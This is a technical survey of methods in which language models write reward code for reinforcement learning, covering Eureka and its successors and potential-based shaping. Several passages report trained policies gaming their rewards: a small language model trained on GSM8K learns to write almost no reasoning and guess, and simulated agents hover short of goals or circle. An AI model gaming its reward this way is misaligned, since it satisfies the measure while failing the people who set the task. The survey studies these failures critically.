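| Episode length | 31.94 | 123.72 | 135.18 | 136.41 |

The velocity reward grew about 200-fold while the posture reward stayed almost the same. GPT-4 concluded that posture was having little effect and revised the function. The code below is condensed, with the constants written directly into the formulas:

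```python
# Round 2: task score 3.79
velocity_reward = exp(forward_velocity / 1.0)
posture_reward = exp(torso_height / 1.0)
total = velocity_reward + posture_reward

# Round 3: task score 4.37
velocity_reward = exp(forward_velocity / 5.0)
posture_reward = exp(torso_height / 10.0)
energy_reward = -exp(norm(actions) / 5.0)
total = velocity_reward + posture_reward + energy_reward
```

Dividing by a larger number makes an exponential grow more slowly, so the velocity reward is no longer far larger than the other terms. Posture still has little effect on the total. In round 2, lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.6 metres would have reduced the agent's reward by about 1.5, less than 1% of what it gained by running. In round 3, the same drop reduces the reward by about 0.07, or 3 to 4% of the gain from running at the same speed. The new energy term probably mattered more. If each of the 21 motor commands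 lies between −1 and 1, this term can vary by about 1.5, nearly as much as the reward for running.

GPT-4's account of its own code can also be wrong. In a revision for a task in which a robot hand turns an object, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. When the object's speed ω exceeds 5, the code subtracts

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

and otherwise it subtracts nothing. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, but only 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and almost zero at 6. A fast spin therefore costs less than a moderate one, which is the opposite of what GPT-4 intended. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka does not compare the explanation with the code. It keeps whichever candidate scores highest, and with one training run per candidate, some of that rise may be chance.

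### The results reported in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Twenty were from Bi-DexHands. The other nine came with Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics cards, and ranged from balancing a pole to controlling the humanoid.

The headline result was that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks (24 of 29). In the detailed results, however, 24 is the number of tasks on which Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards: all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 in Bi-DexHands. Some of the 24 may therefore be ties.

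The second headline figure was an average normalised improvement of 52%. The tasks use different units, so the researchers put each result on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Reference} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score. If the reference reward does better than sparse, its normalised score is 1. Suppose that policies succeed 10% of the time with the sparse reward, 40% with the reference reward and 70% with Eureka's. Eureka's normalised score is then (70 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 2, an improvement of 100% over the reference reward.

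The score can become very large when the reference reward barely beats the sparse one. If the reference reward had reached only 12% in this example, Eureka would have scored 30. To limit this effect, Ma and colleagues clipped every task's score to the range [0, 3] before averaging. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, which would count as 3. The lower limit favours Eureka, since a task on which it did worse than the sparse reward counts as 0 instead of a negative number. An improvement of 52% means an average score of 1.52 on this scale, not that the policies succeeded 52% more often.

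The PPO settings had been tuned for the reference rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the comparison. Eureka also had an advantage, because its search selected rewards using the same task score that was later reported. Each final reward was used in five training runs, so it is less likely that a single lucky run decided the result.

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with their own adaptation of Language to Rewards. They built the adaptation's reward terms from parts of the reference rewards where they could, which gave it information that Eureka did not have. The adaptation kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on harder ones, even when Eureka had completed only its first round. On Pour Water, one of the adaptation's rewards led to success in 7% of attempts.

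#### Rewards unlike the human ones

A language model might reproduce rewards it had seen in training. To check this, the Eureka paper measured the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the reference rewards across the states that agents visited while training on Eureka's rewards in the Isaac tasks. The correlation was mostly weak and tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, even though Eureka's reward worked better than the reference reward.

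The cabinet reward is one of these, with a correlation of −0.30. One of its three terms is e^(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open in metres. This term is 1 when the drawer is closed and more than 2,400 at the 0.39 metres needed for success, while the other two never exceed 1. A reward that rises this steeply may correlate weakly with a gentler one even if both increase as the drawer opens. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 did not copy the reference rewards, but weaker evidence that it found new principles of reward design.

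Eureka can also start from a human reward by treating it as the winner of the first round. On each task where Ma and colleagues tried this, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. On Pour Water, the reference reward led to success in 11% of attempts, and the best revision after one step reached 91%. GPT-4 kept the same three distances, from each hand to its handle and from the kettle's spout to the bucket, but increased the weight on the spout roughly twentyfold relative to the hands. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers are generally good at identifying the relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward.

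#### What the report and the extra rounds add

In one of two experiments that removed parts of the method, GPT-4 received only the task score after each round, without values for the reward's separate components. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. GPT-4 can tell from a low task score that a reward failed, but the component values help it find which part to change.

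The other experiment tested whether revision was better than writing more first drafts. GPT-4 wrote 32 candidates in a single round, the same number as in two ordinary rounds. On both sets of tasks, the best of them did worse than the best reward after two rounds. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from additional rounds across several methods, including Eureka, probably because most revisions only adjust the weights.

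#### Pen spinning

The best-known demonstration was a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen around its fingers. Ma and colleagues first used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy with it. They then trained that policy further with the same reward, but replaced the random targets with a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up one spin. The policy learned to complete many spins in a row.

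Both stages were necessary. A policy that had only learned the random orientations could not complete a single spin, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start. The researchers chose the order of training themselves and used Eureka to write the reward.

### Replacing the report with a person's comments

Some goals are hard to express as a task score. The humanoid's score, for example, measures only speed, so it cannot distinguish a natural run from an awkward one. For such cases, Ma and colleagues tested a version of Eureka in which GPT-4 writes one reward per round, and a person watches the trained policy and describes what to change.

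A person gave four comments over five versions of the reward to teach the humanoid to run. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for a run, GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs, and the humanoid began to waddle like a duck with its torso close to the ground. GPT-4 then added a penalty for a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. The next version discouraged hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore the penalty.

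Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid trained on the best reward from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one shaped by comments, although it ran somewhat slower and its reward had the lower task score. The students had not worked on the project, but each judged only one pair of videos, so the test provides little evidence about other tasks.

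### What Eureka presupposes

Eureka needs access to the state of the simulator. Its rewards use quantities such as the exact position of a fingertip or the angle of a cup, which a simulator can provide at every step. A real robot would have to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. Ma and colleagues suggest either estimating them this way or training in simulation and transferring the policy to a robot. Apart from a preliminary experiment with a hopping robot, they tested Eureka only in simulation. Zheng and colleagues add that it is unclear how reward code could make good use of images or free text, which a language model or a trained network can handle more easily.

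The ordinary version also needs a task score that a program can calculate for any policy, and that score is the search's only source of information about success. Written comments can replace the score, but then a person has to watch a policy in every round.

Eureka needs fast parallel simulation because it trains a policy for every candidate reward function. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards. The method is much less practical with slower simulators. Xie and colleagues used standard environments that they had not optimised for speed, and training a single policy on their harder tasks took up to ten hours. At ten hours each, the 80 candidates in one Eureka search would take 800 hours of training.

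## Later ways of searching for reward code

Eureka trains a policy from scratch on every draft of the reward code that runs, revises only the best draft from the latest round, and needs a task score to choose that draft. Most later methods keep this loop and change one or two of these steps.

### Rejecting rewards before training

Rejecting a bad candidate reward function before training on it saves a whole training run. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARD, which uses recordings of earlier attempts to identify these bad candidates.

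CARD trains a policy on its first draft, stores some of the policy's attempts, and marks each one as a success or a failure. When GPT-4 writes a revised reward, CARD applies the new code to the stored attempts. Sun and colleagues call a reward *order-preserving* if the lowest-scoring success still beats the highest-scoring failure:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \; > \; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$$

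Here |τ| is the number of steps in an attempt. Dividing by it matters because an attempt often ends as soon as the task is complete. Suppose a success lasts 50 steps and earns 0.8 per step, while a failure lasts 200 steps and earns 0.3 per step. Ignoring discounting, the failure has the higher total (60 against 40) but the lower average.

In practice, CARD applies a looser test. A reward function passes if successful attempts score higher than failed ones in more than 80% of comparisons. If it fails, CARD skips the training run and sends GPT-4 feedback on how often the successful attempts scored higher, with details of two attempts. On a door-unlocking task, GPT-4 responded to this kind of feedback by adding a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply.

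A sparse reward passes CARD's test perfectly, because it rewards every success and no failures. The test can therefore detect a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, but not one that gives too little guidance to learn from. It also cannot be used until some policy has succeeded, because it compares successes with failures.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with a first draft and two revisions per task. Its policies matched or beat those trained on expert rewards on 10 tasks, and clearly beat them on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, against 663,000 for Eureka. Most of the difference comes from CARD writing three drafts instead of dozens. The ordering test can cancel at most two training runs per search, because the first draft always needs one.

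### Reusing earlier training

Another way to save computation is to start each policy from one that already works. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, did this with a method called ROSKA. It blends the weights of the best policy so far with random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \alpha \, \theta_{\text{best}} + (1 - \alpha) \, \theta_{\text{random}}$$

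The new policy is a copy of the old one when α = 1 and starts from scratch when α = 0. A copy keeps everything the old policy learned, but a network that has trained for a long time on one reward can be slow to adapt to another.

ROSKA chooses α separately for every candidate. It trains 12 blends for 200 epochs each, where an epoch is a fixed amount of experience and the updates made from it. It first tries six evenly spaced values of α, then uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the value with the greatest expected improvement. ROSKA then trains the best blend for each candidate for another 300 epochs, and the best of the resulting policies for 2,500 more. It also keeps requesting new rewards until one beats the current best.

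Huang and colleagues compared ROSKA with Eureka on six Isaac Gym tasks. Both methods used GPT-4o to write six candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. ROSKA's normalised score was 95.3% higher on average, and it used 80,300 epochs of training against Eureka's 90,000. ROSKA scored 24.34 against Eureka's 9.56 when a Shadow Hand had to turn an object, but only 12.07 against 10.25 when a four-legged robot had to run.

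ROSKA reduced training by only 11% because it used 57,600 epochs, 72% of its total, to choose α. Copying the old policy every time reached 21.58 on the Shadow Hand task, which is most of the gain. On the humanoid, however, copying averaged 6.24, worse than the 7.24 from starting afresh, and its results varied widely between runs.

These scores don't show that ROSKA writes better rewards, because a candidate's score also depends on the policy it starts from. A Eureka policy trains for 3,000 epochs on one reward, while a ROSKA policy may have been trained over five rounds of about 3,000 epochs each, although blending erases part of what it learned. The longer training could explain some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues only want each reward to improve the existing policy, so the final reward might not work for a policy trained from scratch.

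*LaRes* (2025) also reuses experience. It trains a separate policy on each reward in a population and stores all their experience in a shared buffer. Because each reward is code, LaRes can recalculate it for any stored step and use that step to train every policy. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions another policy chose. PPO normally learns only from the current policy's actions.

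According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, LaRes uses Thompson sampling to choose which policy collects the next data. This method favours options that have done well but still tries uncertain ones. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one as a guide, and their policies restart from the best policy.

### Choosing which reward to revise

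Eureka drops a reward as soon as another candidate scores higher, even though a reward that trains a poor policy may need only one more change to work well. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every trained reward in a tree. Each node holds a reward, the idea behind it, its task score and a report on its training, and the node's children are revisions of that reward. The method chooses which reward to revise next using Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play board games.

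The search starts at the root and moves to the child c with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(c) = \frac{Q(c) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda \left( \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln\big(N(p) + 1\big)}{N(c)}} + \sigma\big(v(c)\big) \right)$$

It repeats this until it reaches a node with no children, and the language model then revises the reward there. The formula combines past results with reasons to explore:

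- Q(c) summarises the task scores of c and its descendants. The first term rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.
- N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is large for a reward that the search has rarely visited.
- v(c) is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, which σ rescales. It helps early in a search, when nearly every task score may be zero.
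- λ sets the weight of exploration and falls steadily during the search.

The following invented numbers show how the choice changes. Three rewards share a parent with 12 visits, Q ranges from 0.05 to 0.50, and the rescaled estimates σ(v) are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Reward | Q | Visits | UCT when λ = 1 | UCT when λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 8 | 2.10 | **1.22** |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 2.36 | 0.92 |
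| C | 0.05 | 1 | **2.46** | 0.49 |

Early in the search, when λ is high, RF-Agent revises C because it has hardly explored that design. Later it returns to A, which has the best results.

After training a policy on the revision, RF-Agent updates the value of each reward above it in the tree:

$$Q(s) \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\, Q(s) + \eta \max_{s' \in \text{children}} Q(s')$$

If η were 0.5 and a revision of C scored 0.65, the value of C would rise from 0.05 to 0.35, so a weak reward function's value rises when one of its revisions scores well.

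RF-Agent also prompts the language model for different kinds of revision. The model can change a reward's structure, change only its weights, borrow parts from the best rewards elsewhere in the tree, draw on the sequence of revisions that led to the current reward, or write a reward structurally different from the others. On Swing Cup, one branch added the distance to the handles, then a term for steady rotation, then a term for steady linear movement. For a similar purpose, *R^2E* assigns different roles to parallel calls to the language model.

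Gao and colleagues compared the methods on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 rewards per search. Using GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged a normalised score of 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. The cabinet task dominates both averages. Its reference reward scored 0.11 and its sparse reward 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 becomes more than 10 on the normalised scale. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent averages about 1.34 and Eureka about 1.19, calculated from the published task scores. The gap is wider with the weaker GPT-4o mini, at about 1.25 against 0.83, so the tree search may help more when the model's drafts are poorer.

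On ten Bi-DexHands tasks, each method could try 512 rewards written by GPT-4o mini. On tasks such as stacking blocks, Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the reference reward, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the reference. Each training run takes just under an hour, so 512 runs would occupy one graphics card for nearly three weeks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reduce the number of training runs.

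*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) preserves variety by keeping several separate populations of reward functions. The language model creates a new reward function by altering one or combining several from the same population, and better ones are more likely to be chosen for this. The new function joins that population only if it scores at least the population's average. A design can therefore survive in one population even if it has disappeared from another.

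REvolve is meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a number. People watch pairs of videos and choose the better driving. Each reward function gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, based on these choices. The viewers' written comments go into later prompts. Gao and colleagues tested an automatic version that used the task score instead of human feedback, and with GPT-4o it did about as well as Eureka on the Isaac Gym tasks (2.03 against 2.00). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six previously published methods on an equal budget and found REvolve the strongest overall, although a new method from the same paper beat it.

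### Fitting the weights separately

Language models often pick sensible terms for a reward but give them poor weights. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing the terms and setting the numbers as separate problems. To vary the reward's structure, it extends Eureka by producing a quarter of each batch without the language model, inserting a term from one stored reward into another. To set the numbers, it has the language model write small programs, called critics, that compare short clips of behaviour. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers until the reward agrees with the critics as closely as possible.

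The adjustment uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If R_w(A) is the total reward for clip A when the reward's numbers are w, then

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{R_w(B)}}{e^{R_w(A)} + e^{R_w(B)}}$$

Suppose, for example, that in clip A of the Swing Cup task the hands reach the handles but the cup does not turn, which adds 0.4 to the reward. In clip B, the cup turns to the edge of the success region while the hands stay away from the handles. This adds 4.1 if the turning term has a weight of 5, but only 0.04 if the weight is 0.05. The model gives B a 98% chance of being preferred with a weight of 5 and a 41% chance with a weight of 0.05. If the critics prefer B, fitting will increase a weight of 0.05 without another training run.

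Li and colleagues report that their method outperforms strong baselines and human-designed rewards on a range of robot control tasks. Its critics also come from a language model, so they may be based on the same misunderstanding as the reward they are meant to correct.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) also tunes numbers separately from structure, but the reasoning behind its method is weaker. The method gives each reward term an uncertainty score, which is high when the term does not resemble other reward code in wording or meaning. This score measures how unusual a term is, but an unusual term may be what a task needs. The method also tunes each term on its own before combining them, although the terms compete during training. Mo reports better performance and evaluation that takes less compute across 29 tasks from Isaac Gym and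 Bi-DexHands.

### Searching over what the policy observes

All these methods take the policy's inputs as given. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LIMEN, in which each candidate program contains a reward and a rule for turning the simulator's raw state into the policy's observations. The two can depend on each other, because a policy may be unable to learn from a reward for closing a gap it cannot observe.

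LIMEN keeps an archive of programs in a grid, arranged by number of observations and program complexity. Each cell holds the best program with that combination, and the language model draws on these programs when writing new ones. A short program with few inputs is therefore compared only with similar programs. LIMEN still needs a measure of success for each attempt.

### Feedback without a task score

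A task score may also miss part of what the designer asked for. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that coarse measures such as success rate can produce policies that reach the goal but ignore the instruction. One of its example instructions is "with natural motion, walk to the package and push it with both hands". If the score depended only on the package's final position, a policy that kicked the package there would score just as well.

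Their method, RDA, replaces the task score with the judgement of a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text:

1. The model splits the instruction into subtasks.
2. It writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum with one component per subtask.
3. After training, it looks at images taken at regular intervals from each policy's attempts and scores them against every subtask.
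4. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. The model then revises both the reward and the list of subtasks.

Separate scores can show that a policy walks well but pushes with one hand, which identifies the component the model should change. RDA can also start new policies from the previous best one. Its judgements are limited by the images, which may not show quantities such as force or speed.

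In a racing game, a policy's faults may last only a fraction of a second, so a few still images can miss them. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) therefore compares videos of two trained agents. A complete evaluation video lasts 10 to 30 minutes, but the method uses only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, at ten frames per second. To keep each prompt short, it cuts the video into 15-second clips, at most 12 per comparison. A vision-language model describes how both agents drive in each clip, and a language model reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent.

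The Bradley–Terry model then turns these pairwise choices into a ranking, and a person comments on the winner. Before training, the method also screens new rewards by selecting those that agree best with the preferences collected so far. Like CARD, it uses old recordings to help decide which rewards to train with, but it needs no success or failure labels for them.

### The loop outside robotics

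Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) also applied the loop to communication networks in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*. They used it to train satellites to forward data through a simulated network of 140 satellites. The language model wrote one reward at a time until a short training run delivered more data per second than the same run with an expert's reward. Both language models they tried met that target by the third draft.

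The advantage disappeared in a longer test, in which the policies were trained further and then ran for 12 simulated seconds while the satellites moved. The policy trained with Claude Opus 4.6's reward delivered 3% less data than the one trained with the expert's, with slightly lower delay, and the policy trained with GPT-5.4's reward delivered 9% less. Results varied considerably over the ten runs, but the reversal suggests that a reward can win a short search without producing a better final policy.

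In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used one language model, Kimi K2, to write reward functions for training another, Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. Llama 3.2 is the policy, and the reward function scores its written answer.

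The training algorithm, GRPO, samples four answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Each candidate reward was added to the same three hand-written rewards, two for using the required format and one for the correct answer.

#### Checking the code

Generated code can crash a training run or do something unsafe on the computer that runs it. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore put every candidate through four checks:

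1. A program inspects the code's structure and rejects imports outside a short list of standard libraries.
2. The code runs in a restricted environment without Python's usual built-in functions.
3. The system rebuilds the function with access only to basic mathematics, text matching and the markers that separate reasoning from the answer.
4. A trial call on dummy inputs confirms that the function returns a list of numbers of the right length.

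Each candidate that passed all four was then used to train the small model for 500 steps. Kimi K2 wrote ten rewards in each of five rounds, and from the second round on, its prompt included a ranking of all the earlier rewards. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

#### What the search gained

The model trained with only the three hand-written rewards answered 43.8% of the test questions correctly. Adding the best single candidate raised this to 64.9%, and adding one candidate from each round raised it to 66.0%. Two further training runs with that combination gave 65.2% and 62.7%.

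The best candidate only counted the lines of reasoning and gave full marks for three or more. A model could exploit this by adding empty or useless lines. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and its correct answers contained more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. This is evidence against simple padding, but Ahmadi and colleagues note that it does not rule out subtler tricks.

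The gain came from a few good rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked candidates by F1, which increases with accuracy in their setup. The average F1 was 0.596 in the first round and 0.632 in the fifth. Both are close to the 0.609 for the hand-written rewards alone, so a typical candidate added little.

The researchers also ranked candidates on the same 1,319 test questions used for the final results. This favours the winners, but a gain of 22 percentage points is too large for lucky selection to be the main explanation. Better formatting may account for some of the gain. One combination of three candidates scored 58.5% under the strict format rules and 67.7% when any readable answer counted. There is no score of the second kind for the hand-written rewards alone.

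To test whether the ranking mattered, Ahmadi and colleagues trained the model with five candidates drawn at random, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. They concluded that ranked feedback caused the gain. However, they used only one random draw, and it included a reward that had already cut accuracy to 3.0% by itself, which weakens the evidence. This reward gave a large bonus for correct answers with very short reasoning, and the model learned to write almost no reasoning and then guess.

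Another candidate reward, whose code had passed all four checks, penalised the model whenever the correct answer appeared in its reasoning, to stop it from copying the answer there. The model learned to avoid writing the correct number while it reasoned and then guessed at the end, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%.

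## Functions that estimate task progress

R\* has the language model choose the terms of a reward and fits the numbers in them separately. In ProgressCounts, which Sarukkai and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model does even less. It writes a *progress function*, which picks out the quantities that show how far a task has advanced, but it does not decide how much each quantity contributes to the reward. A fixed procedure, with the same settings for every task in a benchmark, turns the quantities into rewards.

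### What the model writes

A progress function P takes a state s and returns k numbers, one for each subtask, along with k flags:

$$P(s) = \big([x_1, \dots, x_k],\; [y_1, \dots, y_k]\big)$$

The number x_i measures progress on subtask i. The flag y_i is true if x_i should rise as the task advances and false if it should fall. For example, y_i is true if x_i measures how far a drawer is open and false if x_i measures the distance to a target.

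Sarukkai and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which receives three inputs:

- **A description of the state.** This is simulator code that lists the available variables, such as the positions of the hands and the handles.
- **A description of the task, usually one sentence long.** For Swing Cup, it says that two hands must "hold and swing the cup to a target orientation".
- **A small library of helper functions.** The library for Bi-DexHands has three. They calculate the distance between two points, the distance from a point to the goal, and the angle between two orientations.

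The prompt explains that a task may have one or two stages and asks for the variable most closely associated with progress in each. If a stage needs several variables, the model should average them. For Swing Cup, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the following function, shown here with shorter names and comments:

```python
def progress_function(self):
    # Stage 1: grip the handles
    left = self.dist(self.left_hand_pos, self.cup_left_handle_pos)
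    right = self.dist(self.right_hand_pos, self.cup_right_handle_pos)
    grip_distance = (left + right) / 2

    # Stage 2: turn the cup
    rotation_error = self.rot_dist(self.object_rot, self.goal_rot)

    return [grip_distance, rotation_error], [False, False]
```

If both hands are 0.2 metres from their handles and the cup is half a turn from its target, the function returns 0.2 and 3.14. The first number falls to 0 when the hands reach the handles, and the second falls to 0.785 when the cup reaches the edge of the success region. The first is in metres and the second in radians, but the model doesn't have to decide how to weight one against the other.

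The progress function contains none of the constants that the person who wrote the reference reward had to choose. That reward multiplies its turning term by 5 and uses 0.1 to keep the term finite. The version that Sarukkai and colleagues reproduce on their project page also removes the turning term unless both hands are within 0.4 of their handles.

Some of the model's choices still affect training. One is averaging the two distances, which gives the same value when both hands are 0.2 metres from their handles as when one hand is on its handle and the other is 0.4 metres away. Others are how the task is divided into stages and which variables are left out.

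### What people still supply

Someone has to write the helper library for each domain. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate this takes minutes, and all the tasks in a domain can share one library. The Bi-DexHands library is generic, but the one for MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles, contains more of the solution, including a search for the shortest path around walls and a function that finds objects lying on a path. A person also chooses the settings of the procedure that turns progress into rewards.

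According to Sarukkai and colleagues, the user writes only a description of each task. Some descriptions include advice as well as a goal. For one door task, the advice is that pushing will not work, so the hands must catch the handle first. A throwing task is described as having a single stage. For one group of MiniGrid puzzles, the advice is not to worry about the key.

Each task also needs a success test, which ProgressCounts uses to reward success during training and to choose the best of several generated functions. Bi-DexHands provides these tests, but a person would have to write one for a new task. Like Eureka, ProgressCounts needs access to the simulator's state.

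### The trouble with paying for progress

The most obvious way to use a progress function is to reward the agent with its current progress at every step. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1 and each useful action adds 0.1. The episode ends when the agent finishes the task or after 109 steps, and finishing gives an extra reward of 10.

One agent finishes in ten steps. Its progress rewards rise from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1 and add up to 5.5. With the reward of 10 for finishing, its total is 15.5. Another agent reaches 0.9 in nine steps and stays there for the remaining 100. It receives 4.5 in the first nine steps and 90 in the rest, a total of 94.5, without finishing.

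A larger reward for success does not solve this, because without discounting, every step of delay still adds 0.9. If finishing earned 100, an agent that finished at once would get 105.5 and beat the one that never finished, but an agent that hovered for 99 steps and then finished on the last step would get 194.6.

Discounting reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.96, finishing immediately is better than hovering if the reward for success is above 21.5. The designer then has to choose a success reward based on the discount factor and the scale of the progress function, and progress functions were supposed to remove this kind of choice.

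The problem also depends on how episodes end. If the episode continued after success, an agent that stayed at 1.0 would receive more reward than one that stayed around 0.9. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can then favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

Rewarding only increases in progress can also go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point, because it gained reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

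### Potential-based shaping

The standard remedy is to pay for every increase in progress and charge for every decrease. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method, called *potential-based shaping*. It starts with a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number. A progress function that returns a single rising number can serve as Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

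$$F(s, s') = \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this adds to an episode of N steps, write out the discounted sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big]$$

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore collapses, or telescopes, to

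$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is set to zero when the episode ends, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. This term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

In the hovering example without discounting, the finishing agent now receives 0.1 for each of its first nine steps. On its last step, the potential drops from 0.9 to zero, so the agent receives 10 − 0.9 = 9.1. Its total is 10, the same as the reward for success. The hovering agent receives 0.9 on the way up and nothing while it hovers, then loses 0.9 when time runs out, for a total of zero. With a discount factor of 0.96, each step of hovering would give it a reward of −0.036.

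The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are kept, the state with no reward becomes the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero makes the rewarded state the better choice again. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short.

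### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change which policies are optimal for the task, however bad the potential is. They also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without some knowledge of the task's rules and rewards.

The guarantee covers the designer's original reward. If a stray finger can pass the Swing Cup test, a policy that passes this way remains just as good after shaping. The theorem also describes optimal policies, and training may end long before it finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

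*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that in Q-learning, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates of the returns and then training on the original reward. A good potential therefore helps the agent learn faster, while a bad one introduces errors that the agent must unlearn. If the initial estimates are too low, the agent can take extremely long to find the goal.

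Even a perfect potential does not ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. When they started the Q-learning estimates at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. It learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, and its performance was steadier when they started at 0.01.

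Müller and Kudenko also derived a problem with small improvements. If an action raises the potential by δ, the shaping reward is negative whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

When progress is used as the potential, an agent at a progress of 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.96 loses reward for any gain smaller than 0.0375. It would lose slightly more by standing still. But if its value estimates start at zero, an action that makes such a small gain looks worse than actions it has not tried. Müller and Kudenko suggest correcting this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, although this can make ending an episode look too attractive or too unattractive.

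#### Shaping with an unreliable potential

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), a vision-language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score from these choices, and the score becomes the potential. In one experiment, the researchers controlled the quality of the potential, which gives some idea of how much that quality matters.

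For a door-opening task, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a set proportion of the time. Learning improved once at least 60% of the answers were right. When most were wrong, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than with the success reward alone. Even when every answer was wrong, they learned the task and eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

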